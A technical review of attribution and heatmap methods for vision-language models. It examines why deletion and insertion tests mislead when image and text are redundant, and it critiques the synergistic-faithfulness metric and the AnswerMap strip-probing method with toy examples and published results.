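Both formulas scale the highest score to 1, however small it was. The first does this whenever the highest score is positive, and the second whenever the highest and lowest scores differ.

For example, suppose a VLM answers questions about the colour of a car and the colour of a banana. It gives "red" a probability of 0.90 with the photo of the car and 0.30 without it. It gives "yellow" a probability of 0.900 with the photo of the banana and 0.894 without it. Covering one region at a time produces these drops:

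| Region | Drop for "red" (car) | Drop for "yellow" (banana) | Value on either heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 0.40 | 0.004 | 1 |
| The surface under it | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Background, left | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.125 |
| Background, right | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.125 |
| Whole image | 0.60 | 0.006 | not shown |

The heatmap values come from dividing each drop by the highest one. The maps are identical, although the photo mattered 100 times more for the car. Both would pass the pointing game, since both peak on the object. (The regional drops in this example add up to the effect of the whole image, which real occlusion scores usually don't.)

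Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, encountered this problem with classifiers that detect damaged grain, and addressed it by dividing a whole set of maps by one shared value. If the car and the banana shared a scale, the banana would get 1% of the full colour and its map would look blank. A shared scale works only for maps from the same method, and a user with a single map has nothing to compare it with.

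A number beside the map would be more useful. For an answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, the image's total effect can be written as

$$T = \log p(y \mid I, q) - \log p(y \mid q).$$

The second term is the log-probability of the same answer from the same model without the image. *BTS* (2026) computes it by removing the image tokens from the input and running the network on the question and the words written so far. This takes one extra text-only pass per word. In the example, $T$ is 1.10 for the car and 0.007 for the banana. Measuring the change in probability is also more sensitive than checking whether the answer changes, because an answer can stay the same after the model's internal support for it has weakened substantially (*Seeing without Looking*).

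But $T$ can be large even when the content of the picture didn't matter. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine VLMs blank images and found that the Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases. A refusal makes the original answer much less probable, which makes $T$ large. Printing a second number would help, one that compares the answer's probability on the real image with its average on other images of the same kind, as in the X-ray swaps. If a model answers "Yes" to every X-ray with the same confidence, this second number is zero.

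Some attribution methods already supply a total, such as integrated gradients, which satisfy completeness, and Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to measure how strongly each image and question token pulls the model towards or away from its text-only answer. They sum over the image tokens to get the image's total pull, and combine the average pulls of text and image into one score for language prior bias. On a benchmark designed to expose such bias, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

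Other studies compute a total and then discard it. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a VLM, takes absolute values and reports only the shares of text and image. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) does much the same with Shapley values:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_I + \Phi_T}$$

$\Phi_I$ and $\Phi_T$ are the sums of the absolute values for image and text tokens. An image share of 50% could mean that both inputs had a large effect or that both had almost none. If one region raises the answer's probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, they add 0.6 to $\Phi_I$ even though their combined effect is zero.

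When the question and the photo both point to "yellow", a model that ignores the photo can have the same near-zero total effect $T$ as one that would notice a green banana. Telling them apart requires testing both on a photo of a green banana.

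## Why deletion tests mislead when text and image overlap

The banana photo raises the probability of "yellow" only from 0.894 to 0.900, which also makes it hard to grade heatmaps with deletion and insertion tests. If the probability stays between these values while a tester removes or restores parts of the photo, the area under either curve is between 0.894 and 0.900 for every possible heatmap. A map that marks the banana and a map of random noise can therefore differ by at most 0.006 on either test.

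Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, work through the extreme case. Suppose a model $f$ is fully confident in its answer, and the image $I$ and the question $T$ are each enough to produce it. Let $I_k$ be the share $k$ of image patches that a heatmap ranks highest. Because the deletion test leaves the question in place, the confidence stays at 1 however many of these patches are gone:

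$$\int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k,\, T)\, dk = 1$$

This is the worst possible deletion score, even though the map is perfect. Insertion restores the same patches to a blurred image $I_\emptyset$, again with the question in place, so the confidence is already 1 before the first patch returns:

$$\int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k,\, T)\, dk = 1$$

Every map, even a random one, gets this perfect insertion score. Every map also scores 1 on the deletion test, so neither test can distinguish a good map from a random one. Researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which here gives 0 for every map.

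This argument relies on knowing what a perfect map looks like. Ky and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and use the box that a person drew around the racket as the perfect map. Removing the boxed patches hardly lowers the model's confidence. But the box is only plausible, meaning that it marks what a person would consider relevant, which may not be what the model used. If the model used the racket and the question as overlapping evidence, the box is also faithful, and the test wrongly gives it a poor score. If the model answers "Yes" whatever the photo shows, the box is unfaithful and the poor score is correct. Telling these cases apart would require testing the model with the racket but without the question, and the model would then have no information about which object to look for.

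### Rankings from patches and from words

Ky and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and a random map on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model. The InternVL model is named InternVL-3.5 in the main text, but the files listed in the appendix are those of InternVL2. The questions came from RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar. CVBench includes multiple-choice questions about counting objects, and MMStar's designers filtered out questions that a model could answer without the image.

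They calculated insertion minus deletion twice for each method, first blurring image patches while keeping the question intact, then replacing question words with a padding token while keeping the image intact. They compared the two resulting rankings of methods with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of methods ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

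Overall, $\tau$ was −0.06. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine entries, the two rankings ordered 17 the same way and 19 the opposite way, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. On RePOPE $\tau$ was 0.22 and on MMStar it was 0.50, but with so few methods even 0.50 is not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$).

Ky and colleagues attribute this disagreement to redundancy between image and text, which is only one possible cause. If a method ranks patches well but words badly, the two lists should differ even if the tests work perfectly. Ky and colleagues chose these datasets because their designers had tried to remove questions that text alone can answer. The more of these questions the designers removed, the less of the disagreement redundancy can explain.

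A result in the appendix gives another reason for caution. A random order should average about zero on insertion minus deletion, because both tests then show the model random selections of every size. But on LLaVA, randomly ranking the words in RePOPE questions gave an average of −0.633. Redundancy can't explain this. The software may have reused the same random order, which would matter because RePOPE's questions are so alike.

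On Qwen, every method's average image score was between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets. The scores for individual questions had standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.11, so some of the curves moved, and redundancy doesn't fully explain the near-zero averages. On the questions where the curves moved, the methods ordered the patches no better than chance.

### Scoring pairs instead of parts

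Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, had already argued that researchers should stop relying on explanations built for one kind of input when a model combines several. In his example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap marks a hazy part of the lung, and a separate method marks "cough" in the notes. Both results look sensible, but they don't show whether the model combined the two clues or used only the word. The importance of a patch can depend on which words are present, and a single score per patch can't express that.

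Agarwal proposes a criterion called synergistic faithfulness. A tester keeps only the highlighted parts of one input, leaves the other inputs intact, and checks that the answer stays the same. The tester then removes those parts and checks that the output changes substantially. This procedure still alters one input at a time, so it has the same problem with redundancy. If a patient's notes are enough for the diagnosis, removing the correctly highlighted image patches doesn't change the output, and a correct map fails the test.

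Ky and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, which they derive from game theory. They treat patches and words as players in a team, and let $\nu(S)$ be the model's confidence when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible. For a patch $i$ and a word $j$, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \nu(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S \cup \{j\}) + \nu(S).$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.2 with neither part, 0.3 with either one and 0.9 with both. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is synergy. If either part alone instead raises the confidence to 0.8, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.5, which is redundancy.

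The result can depend on what else is visible. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, therefore averages it over all sets $S$ of the other parts:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|M|-|S|-2)!}{(|M|-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Here $M$ is the set of all patches and words, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The weights add up to one, and each possible size of $S$ gets the same total weight. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses half of this index as the explanation itself, with one value for each pair of patch and word. Calculating the index exactly is infeasible for a large model, because 2,000 parts have $2^{2000}$ combinations.

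Ky and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the top-ranked patches $I_k$ as one block and the top-ranked words $T_k$ as another. They measure the interaction of the two blocks in only two situations. In the insertion version, nothing else is visible:

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \emptyset) - f(\emptyset, T_k) + f(\emptyset, \emptyset)$$

In the deletion version, everything else is visible:

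$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

Here $\emptyset$ stands for a fully blurred image or a fully padded question. Synergistic faithfulness is the average of the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{syn}} = \frac12 \int_0^1 \big(\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{ins}}(k) + \mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}}(k)\big)\, dk$$

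With ten values of $k$, this takes 62 runs of the model.

To check the shortcut, they compared it with a more complete Shapley calculation on 200 image-question pairs. They kept the two blocks and divided everything else into six groups, each a mixture of patches and words. This gave eight players and 256 combinations, few enough to calculate the index exactly. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92. The shortcut took an average of 11 seconds per pair, compared with 281 for the exact calculation.

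The shortcut and the eight-player game agree partly because they share two cases. The shortcut measures only the cases where none or all of the six background groups are visible, and these have a combined weight of 2/7 in the eight-player game. The correlation also compares scores across questions, so it mainly shows that both calculations identify the same questions as synergistic. It was 0.90 even for random maps. The check supports using the shortcut to estimate interaction, but it doesn't test whether a higher score means a more faithful map.

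### What the score rewards

We can test that with toy models, because we know how they work. Suppose only one patch and one word, out of many, carry relevant evidence. A perfect explainer would rank those two first.

If the model needs both cues, its confidence is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Once the blocks contain the cues, the insertion version gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and the deletion version gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so the perfect explainer scores +1.

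If either cue is enough, the same explainer scores −1, because it gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for insertion and 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for deletion. An explainer that ranks the cues last scores 0 in both models, because its blocks don't contain the cues until the end. The worst explainer therefore scores higher than the perfect one when image and text are redundant.

The table adds two other toy models and compares the score with the ordinary image test, insertion minus deletion with the question intact.

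| How the model decides | Image test, cues first | Image test, cues last | Synergistic faithfulness, cues first | Synergistic faithfulness, cues last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either cue enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Each cue adds 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the word counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ky and colleagues designed their score, synergistic faithfulness, to avoid the problem in the second row, where the image test can't separate the two explainers. Their score separates them but ranks them in the wrong order. In the third row, where the model adds up the evidence, the old test works but the new score can't separate the explainers. The new score measures how strongly the selected patches and words depend on each other, so a faithful map scores high only if the model combines them in that way.

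The score also measures the heatmap and the word scores jointly. Suppose a method places the cue patch a fraction $a$ of the way down its patch ranking and the cue word a fraction $b$ of the way down its word ranking. The score for the model that needs both is then $1 - \max(a, b)$, so a method with a perfect heatmap scores 0 if it ranks the cue word last. Random rankings average 1/3, so a positive score alone is not evidence that a method works.

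### How much redundancy the datasets contain

Ky and colleagues chose datasets that reduce the risk of penalising faithful maps. If most questions need both image and text, most test cases resemble the first row of the table. They left out captioning for the same reason, because a fixed instruction such as "Describe this image" gives the explainer no informative words to rank.

Partial information decomposition offers a separate check on this choice. It divides the information that image and text together provide about a model's answer into four parts:

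$$\text{total} = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to image} + \text{unique to text} + \text{synergistic}$$

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these parts for 20 VLMs on six benchmarks. On MMStar and POPE, the synergistic share was larger than the share unique to text. On PMC-VQA, which contains medical images, more than 60% of the information was unique to text. These results support using MMStar and, less directly, RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE. Fang and colleagues didn't test CVBench.

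POPE may still contain a good deal of redundancy. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied 26 models on four benchmarks and found significant redundancy only on POPE. They suggest that for common objects, the language prior often agrees with the photo, so the picture and the object's name can each support the answer. On such questions, synergistic faithfulness would lower the score of a map that marks the right object.

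Xiu and colleagues also explain that the standard measure of interaction in information theory equals redundancy minus synergy, so a value near zero can mean that both are absent or that both are large and cancel out. Synergistic faithfulness has the same ambiguity with the sign reversed. The decomposition measures redundancy and synergy separately, but both teams estimated it for multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers and replaced the missing input with noise. Their results describe whole benchmarks and don't show which individual questions are redundant.

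Testing only on synergistic questions also limits where the ranking applies. A hospital, for example, can't assume that the method that scores best on MMStar gives the most faithful maps for medical questions that the model answers largely from text.

### The ranking of heatmap methods

AttnLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers, came out slightly ahead of attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention. The newest methods in the comparison, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, were designed for generative VLMs and finished just above random. (LLaVA-CAM is a smoothed form of Grad-CAM, and "input × gradient" multiplies each input value by its gradient.)

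| Synergistic faithfulness, average over three models | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
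| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

AttnLRP beats random rankings by only 0.029, less than a quarter of its own standard deviation, and rollout by only 0.001. For a rough sense of scale, random rankings get a third of the perfect score in the toy model that needs both cues. If that ratio held here, a perfect method would score about 0.22, and AttnLRP would be a fifth of the way from random to perfect. The true ratio may be quite different, because real evidence usually covers many patches.

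A small gap between a heatmap method and random maps can still be reliable. Much of the spread in scores comes from the models and questions rather than the heatmap methods. On MMStar, random maps for InternVL scored 0.172, while the best method for LLaVA scored 0.072. Ky and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between VLMs, datasets and individual questions. After this adjustment, AttnLRP still had an advantage of 0.029 over random maps ($p < 0.001$), and TAM and LLaVA-CAM each had an advantage of 0.008.

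The ranking of methods is less stable than the averages suggest. Gradient-weighted attention was best on CVBench and MMStar but fell behind Grad-CAM on RePOPE. On Qwen alone, Grad-CAM led on RePOPE with 0.079, and gradient-weighted attention tied with random on MMStar at 0.068. The results also depend on how each method was implemented. Ky and colleagues had to leave out a rule that AttnLRP's developers recommend for image layers, because it caused numerical errors, and they ran integrated gradients with only five steps along its path.

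They suspect that TAM and LLaVA-CAM did badly because these methods favour whatever is visually striking. In one example, the question is how many scarves are in the picture, and both maps highlight a bright red mat on the ground. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. They also claim that such methods often do well on image tests by highlighting striking objects, then fail on text. Their tables hardly support this for LLaVA and InternVL. Across the six combinations of these two models with the three datasets, LLaVA-CAM's image score was below random in five and TAM's in four.

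On those two models, the ordinary image test separated some methods more clearly than synergistic faithfulness did. For LLaVA on RePOPE, rollout had an image score of 0.141 and LLaVA-CAM had −0.133, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.37. Their synergistic faithfulness scores were 0.036 and 0.029, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04. Redundancy evidently doesn't make image deletion and insertion useless on every dataset.

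### Interaction without the right reasoning

Even a map that captures how image and text interact may not show whether the model combined them properly. Agarwal had called for artificial tasks in which researchers know what each input contributes, and he helped create one, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026). The team trained two copies of the same network on pictures of coloured shapes in a grid, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?"

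One copy was trained on pictures that also contained blue pentagons in the wrong places, so it had to learn what "left of" means. The other was trained on pictures where every blue pentagon was in the right place, so it could count them all without checking location. The second copy was perfect on its own kind of picture but fell to 49% on the harder kind, where it correctly answered only 8% of questions with two location conditions.

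The explanation methods mostly failed to expose the shortcut. MultiViz put about 44% of its map's weight on the marked objects for both networks. MultiSHAP put 62% there for the network that used locations and 69% for the shortcut network. EMAP, which gives a single number for the whole model, attributed about 60% of the shortcut network's predictive power to interaction between image and text.

Belsare and colleagues say that EMAP hallucinates synergy here, but the high synergy score may be reasonable. To count blue pentagons, the network has to read "blue pentagon" in the question and find the matching shapes in the picture, which requires both inputs. It wrongly ignores the location, but that error would be compatible with a high synergy score.

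### Removing patches and words together

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) deals with redundancy more simply. It runs deletion and insertion tests on the image alone, then on image patches and question words together. If either cue is enough for an answer, the model's confidence falls only when both are removed.

Unlike synergistic faithfulness, joint insertion minus deletion works in the toy models whether the model needs both cues, needs only one or adds them up. In each case, the perfect explainer scores 1, the one that ranks the cues last scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Ky and colleagues' method already computes the two outputs this score needs, $f(I_k, T_k)$ and $f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k)$, so they could calculate it without any extra runs.

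The joint test can also mislead about heatmaps, because much of the score can come from the words. In the same three toy models, an explainer that ranks the cue word first and the patches at random still averages 0.5. With real models, removing the question may also leave nothing to answer, so the model's confidence can collapse even if the heatmap is noise. A tester would need to report the image-only score as well, but that score is still flat on a redundant question.

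## Asking the model about each strip of the image: the AnswerMap tests

Redundancy can also occur within the image. If a photo shows two dogs, covering either one leaves the model just as sure of "dog", so occlusion gives both dogs a score near zero. A tester can avoid this by showing the model only one part of the photo at a time. Each dog then scores high, because the model can recognise it without the other.

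*AnswerMap*, a September 2026 paper from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and Edge Hill University in England, builds heatmaps by asking the model about each strip of the image. The method needs only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", not gradients or attention weights.

### Rows times columns

The software cuts the image into $K$ horizontal strips and, separately, into $K$ vertical strips. It shows the model one strip at a time, without saying where the strip came from, and asks whether the queried thing, such as "the brown dog", is present. It then reads the model's raw scores $z$ for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply and turns them into a probability of "yes", $r_i$, for row $i$:

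$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}}}$$

Each column $j$ gets a probability $c_j$ in the same way, and the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ gets the product:

$$M_{ij} = r_i\, c_j$$

An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs of the model. Occlusion on the same grid takes 65, one for each cell and one for the intact image.

Suppose a 3-by-3 grid has a dog in the right cell of the middle row. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for strips that contain the dog and 0.1 for the others.

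| | Left column (0.1) | Middle column (0.1) | Right column (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Middle row (0.9) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 (dog) |
| Bottom row (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The map has one clear peak, in the right place. But if there are two dogs, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, the map has four peaks:

| | Left column (0.9) | Middle column (0.1) | Right column (0.9) |
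|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.81 (dog) | 0.09 | 0.81 (empty) |
| Middle row (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Bottom row (0.9) | 0.81 (empty) | 0.09 | 0.81 (dog) |

Two of the peaks are false. Dogs at the top right and bottom left would produce the same six probabilities, so it's impossible to work out from these numbers which cells are empty. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Two dogs in the same row don't cause the problem, because their row crosses their columns only where the dogs are.

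Thin strips locate an object more precisely but may show too little of it for the model to recognise. On a sample of 296 queries, the maps agreed best with the model's own pointing at 6 strips per direction and hardly at all at 40. The team therefore also tried multiplying a 3-by-3 map by a 5-by-5 map, which again takes 16 runs. This sharpens the peak but doesn't remove false peaks, because the result is still a row profile times a column profile.

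### Necessary and sufficient regions

Occlusion tests whether a region is necessary for the output, given the rest of the image, while asking about a single strip tests whether that region is sufficient on its own. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures both for classifiers. It measures necessity by changing a single feature and counting how often the output changes, and sufficiency by holding that feature fixed, varying all the others and counting how often the output stays the same.

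The smallest region that lets a classifier recognise an object can be very different from the smallest region whose removal prevents recognition. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for both in a photo of seals. A small patch with part of one seal's face and its whiskers was enough for over 90% confidence. The region they had to remove was much larger, because it had to include all the evidence for seals. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, give the example of an image with two dogs, where either dog is enough for the label "dog", so removing only one doesn't prevent recognition.

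A region can also be necessary without being sufficient. To answer "Is the dog left of the cat?", a model needs to see both animals, so a strip that shows only the dog isn't enough. Occlusion would give both animals a high score. Neither kind of score is more faithful in general, so a heatmap should be labeled with the kind it shows.

Strips can also expose a shortcut. In the four-cell picture of a cow in a meadow, the model's confidence in "cow" was 0.05, plus 0.15 if the cow was visible and 0.70 if the grass was. The top row (cow and sky) would score 0.20, the bottom row (grass and fence) 0.75, the left column (cow and grass) 0.90 and the right column (sky and fence) 0.05. Multiplying each cell's row and column scores gives 0.18 for the cow, 0.68 for the grass, 0.04 for the fence and 0.01 for the sky. The map correctly shows that the model relies mostly on the grass. This works because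 the software asks about the same thing the model was judging, the presence of a cow.

### Two tests

The team tested the method mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters. In the agreement test, the model received a description of an object and had to write the coordinates of its centre. The team then checked whether the heatmap was high at that point. The score, AUC, is the chance that the map gives the cell containing the model's point a higher value than a random cell, so a random map would score about 0.5. The test used 800 examples from the main dataset, RefCOCOg, which contains photos with descriptions that single out one object.

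The deletion test used 400 questions from TextVQA, which is about text in photos, and 800 from GQA, which is about objects and how they relate. The model had answered all of them correctly. The software put each map on an 8-by-8 grid, painted the image grey in the eight cells with the highest values, and asked the question again. The score is the share of answers that changed.

| | Agreement with pointing, RefCOCOg (AUC) | Answers changed by deletion, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed by deletion, GQA (%) |
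|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The combined 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 map raised the agreement to 0.853. The methods rank differently in the agreement and deletion tests. TAM, the token activation map, came second in agreement but fourth in deletion on TextVQA. It also ran under different conditions, since it explains a word the model has already written. Occlusion and gradient-weighted attention had almost the same agreement, but in the deletion test occlusion changed the TextVQA answers 12 percentage points more often.

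The same team designed the method and both tests, and the comparison leaves out RISE, which also works without access to the model's internals. But the team included two useful checks, in which agreement was exactly 0.500 for maps built from a blank image and 0.475 for maps built from another example's photo. So the method doesn't score well by favouring the centre of the picture or guessing a location from the description.

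### What agreement with pointing measures

The agreement test doesn't use human annotations, but on RefCOCOg this makes little difference, because Qwen3-VL-4B's points fell inside the human box for 94.5% of the descriptions. A map that agrees with the model's pointing therefore nearly always agrees with the human box too. This makes the test close to a localisation test, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

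The test also suits AnswerMap particularly well. The software asks the model whether "the brown dog" is present in a strip, then grades the map by asking the same model to locate "the brown dog". Both prompts ask the model to find a named thing, but many questions people ask a VLM require something else. In a test of VLMs for robotics, *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) found that one size of the model Molmo2 did better than another at answering questions but worse at pointing, which suggests that the two tasks draw on different abilities.

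A model's own statements are also a weak reference for what its answers depend on. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs only part of the available evidence, such as a film's poster without its plot summary, asked whether the missing part would change their answer, and then supplied it. On the film task, where the models had to name the genres, the median rate of changed answers was 70.1%. The median rate of predicted changes did not exceed 9.6% on any of the four tasks. Pointing at a dog is simpler than predicting one's own behaviour and may well be more reliable, but it only gives the dog's location, not whether the model's answer depends on that part of the image.

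To locate an object, asking the model to point takes less compute and is usually more accurate than using AnswerMap. The average position of AnswerMap's values fell inside the human-drawn box for 67.5% of the RefCOCOg descriptions, 27 percentage points below the model's own pointing. The map did better only for Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM that points badly and gave no readable coordinates for 30% of the descriptions. Its points were right 46.7% of the time, and its maps were right 57.7% of the time.

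The very low score for attention comes from layer 15, which the team chose as the "best" layer after comparing all 36 on 200 of the RefCOCOg examples. It then scored below both the last layer and a random map. The team may have chosen it because it did better than the last layer on another measure, the correlation between the map's average position and the model's point (0.22 against −0.04). On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected layer reached an AUC of 0.634.

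The paper attributes attention's poor scores to attention sinks, and *Bits, Not Boxes* supports this. When its team averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's attention over all layers and heads, the peak fell on the top-left corner of the image for 89% of questions about COCO photos. The peak hit the object 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a random image token. The team then compared the attention under each question with the attention under a general request to describe the image, and gave more weight to the layers where the question shifted attention most. This raised the hit rate to 89.1%. AnswerMap's result therefore shows that raw attention locates objects badly, but not how asking about strips would compare with corrected attention.

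On TextVQA, however, plain average attention and three other methods produced more faithful maps than the same correction did in deletion and insertion tests, which used 200 questions for each of three models. A method that is very good at finding the named object can therefore still rank the evidence for an answer badly.

### What deletion measures

The deletion test is better evidence of faithfulness, because it changes the image and checks whether the answer changes. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 53.4% of the TextVQA answers, compared with 8.2% for random regions. Blurring the region instead of painting it grey changed 54.0%, so the grey paint probably didn't cause the effect.

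Attention did no better than random deletion on GQA, and *AIM-CoT* (2025) reports similarly small effects on two other benchmarks. Masking the 50 most attended regions lowered the average performance of four VLMs by 0.73% on M3CoT and 0.55% on ScienceQA. Such small drops may mean that the attended regions don't matter, or that the models hardly need the images for these questions.

Occlusion directly measures whether each cell is necessary, but it covers one cell at a time, while the deletion test removes eight at once. This may explain why AnswerMap beats occlusion here. If a shop's name appears on both the sign and the window, covering either one leaves the answer unchanged, so occlusion may rank both low. AnswerMap can mark both because each name is readable in its own strip, and deleting them together changes the answer.

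Occlusion might also have done better in its standard form. The paper describes its baselines as "answer-free", meaning that they don't use the model's answer. If that includes occlusion, its scores don't measure the drop in the answer's probability, as they normally would.

The arrangement of the deleted cells could also matter. AnswerMap multiplies rows by columns, so its highest cells tend to lie close together. Eight neighbouring cells can cover a whole word that eight scattered ones would leave partly legible. The paper matches its random regions to the maps by number of cells but doesn't mention matching their arrangement. Moving the same eight-cell shape to another part of the photo would be a stricter control.

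On the other three models, all larger, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion almost disappeared:

| TextVQA answers changed (%) | AnswerMap | Occlusion | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.4 | 48.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.1 | 50.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 45.8 | 45.0 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |

With 400 questions, a lead of 0.8 points is about three answers. AnswerMap's remaining advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it took 1.25 seconds to produce a map from the 30-billion-parameter model, while occlusion took 5.90 seconds.

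### Whether the map explains the answer

AnswerMap's values don't depend on the answer the model gave. If a user asks "What colour is the bus?", the software asks the model about each strip separately, and the map is the same whether the model answered "red" or "blue". The software inserts the user's query unchanged, which can produce slightly strange questions. For a TextVQA question, it might ask the model whether "What does the sign say?" is present in the strip. The deletion results show that the method still often finds the right region.

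*GridProbe* (Eltahir, Ayash and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method from the same two universities, stays closer to the original question. It arranges 144 video frames in a 12-by-12 grid, shows the model one row or column at a time, and asks the original multiple-choice question each time. It then records the probability of the most likely option. As in AnswerMap, a frame's score is its row's value times its column's value. *GridProbe* uses these scores to choose frames and treats high confidence as a sign of relevance, even if the option is wrong. For a heatmap, one could instead record the probability of the model's original answer. The map would then show which strips are enough to produce that answer.

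The *AnswerMap* paper also says that its design guarantees reliance on the image. The guarantee holds for a location computed from the map, because the model gets the same question with every strip and only the picture differs. It doesn't hold for the answer the model wrote when it saw the whole image. A model that says "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow can still recognise the banana in a strip, so the map will mark the banana.

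In the paper's own experiment, the team deleted the whole image to find out which correct answers needed it. The height of the map's peak predicted this no better than chance (AUC 0.49), so a high peak isn't evidence that the answer came from the image.

Deleting the map's region changed 57.4% of the answers that had needed the image and 22.0% of those that hadn't. The second figure is based on only about 40 questions, but is surprisingly high for answers the model could give without the image. The model may guess correctly from the question when it has no image, but read the wrong text from the image when only the relevant text is deleted.

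The map's highest value, its peak, was more useful for questions about whether an object is in the photo, where the strip question is nearly the same as the original. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "Yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object wasn't there. The peak separated the correct claims from the false ones with an AUC of 0.833.

The paper concludes that a hallucinated claim is "anchored nowhere", but its deletion results suggest otherwise:

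| "Yes" answers changed (%) | Map's region deleted | Random region deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0 | 1.4 |
| Object absent | 69.5 | 11.2 |

False claims were generally easier to overturn, but deleting the map's region overturned them about six times as often as deleting a random region, so many of them seem to have depended on a specific part of the photo. The model may have mistaken a similar object for the one in the question. In that case the map shows what the model based its wrong answer on, and a blank map would have been unfaithful.

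The team also tested whether the map helps the model answer questions, by adding a close-up of the marked region to 500 TextVQA questions. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. According to the abstract, the map's close-up fixes half of the model's wrong answers (21 of 42). The random close-up fixed 16.

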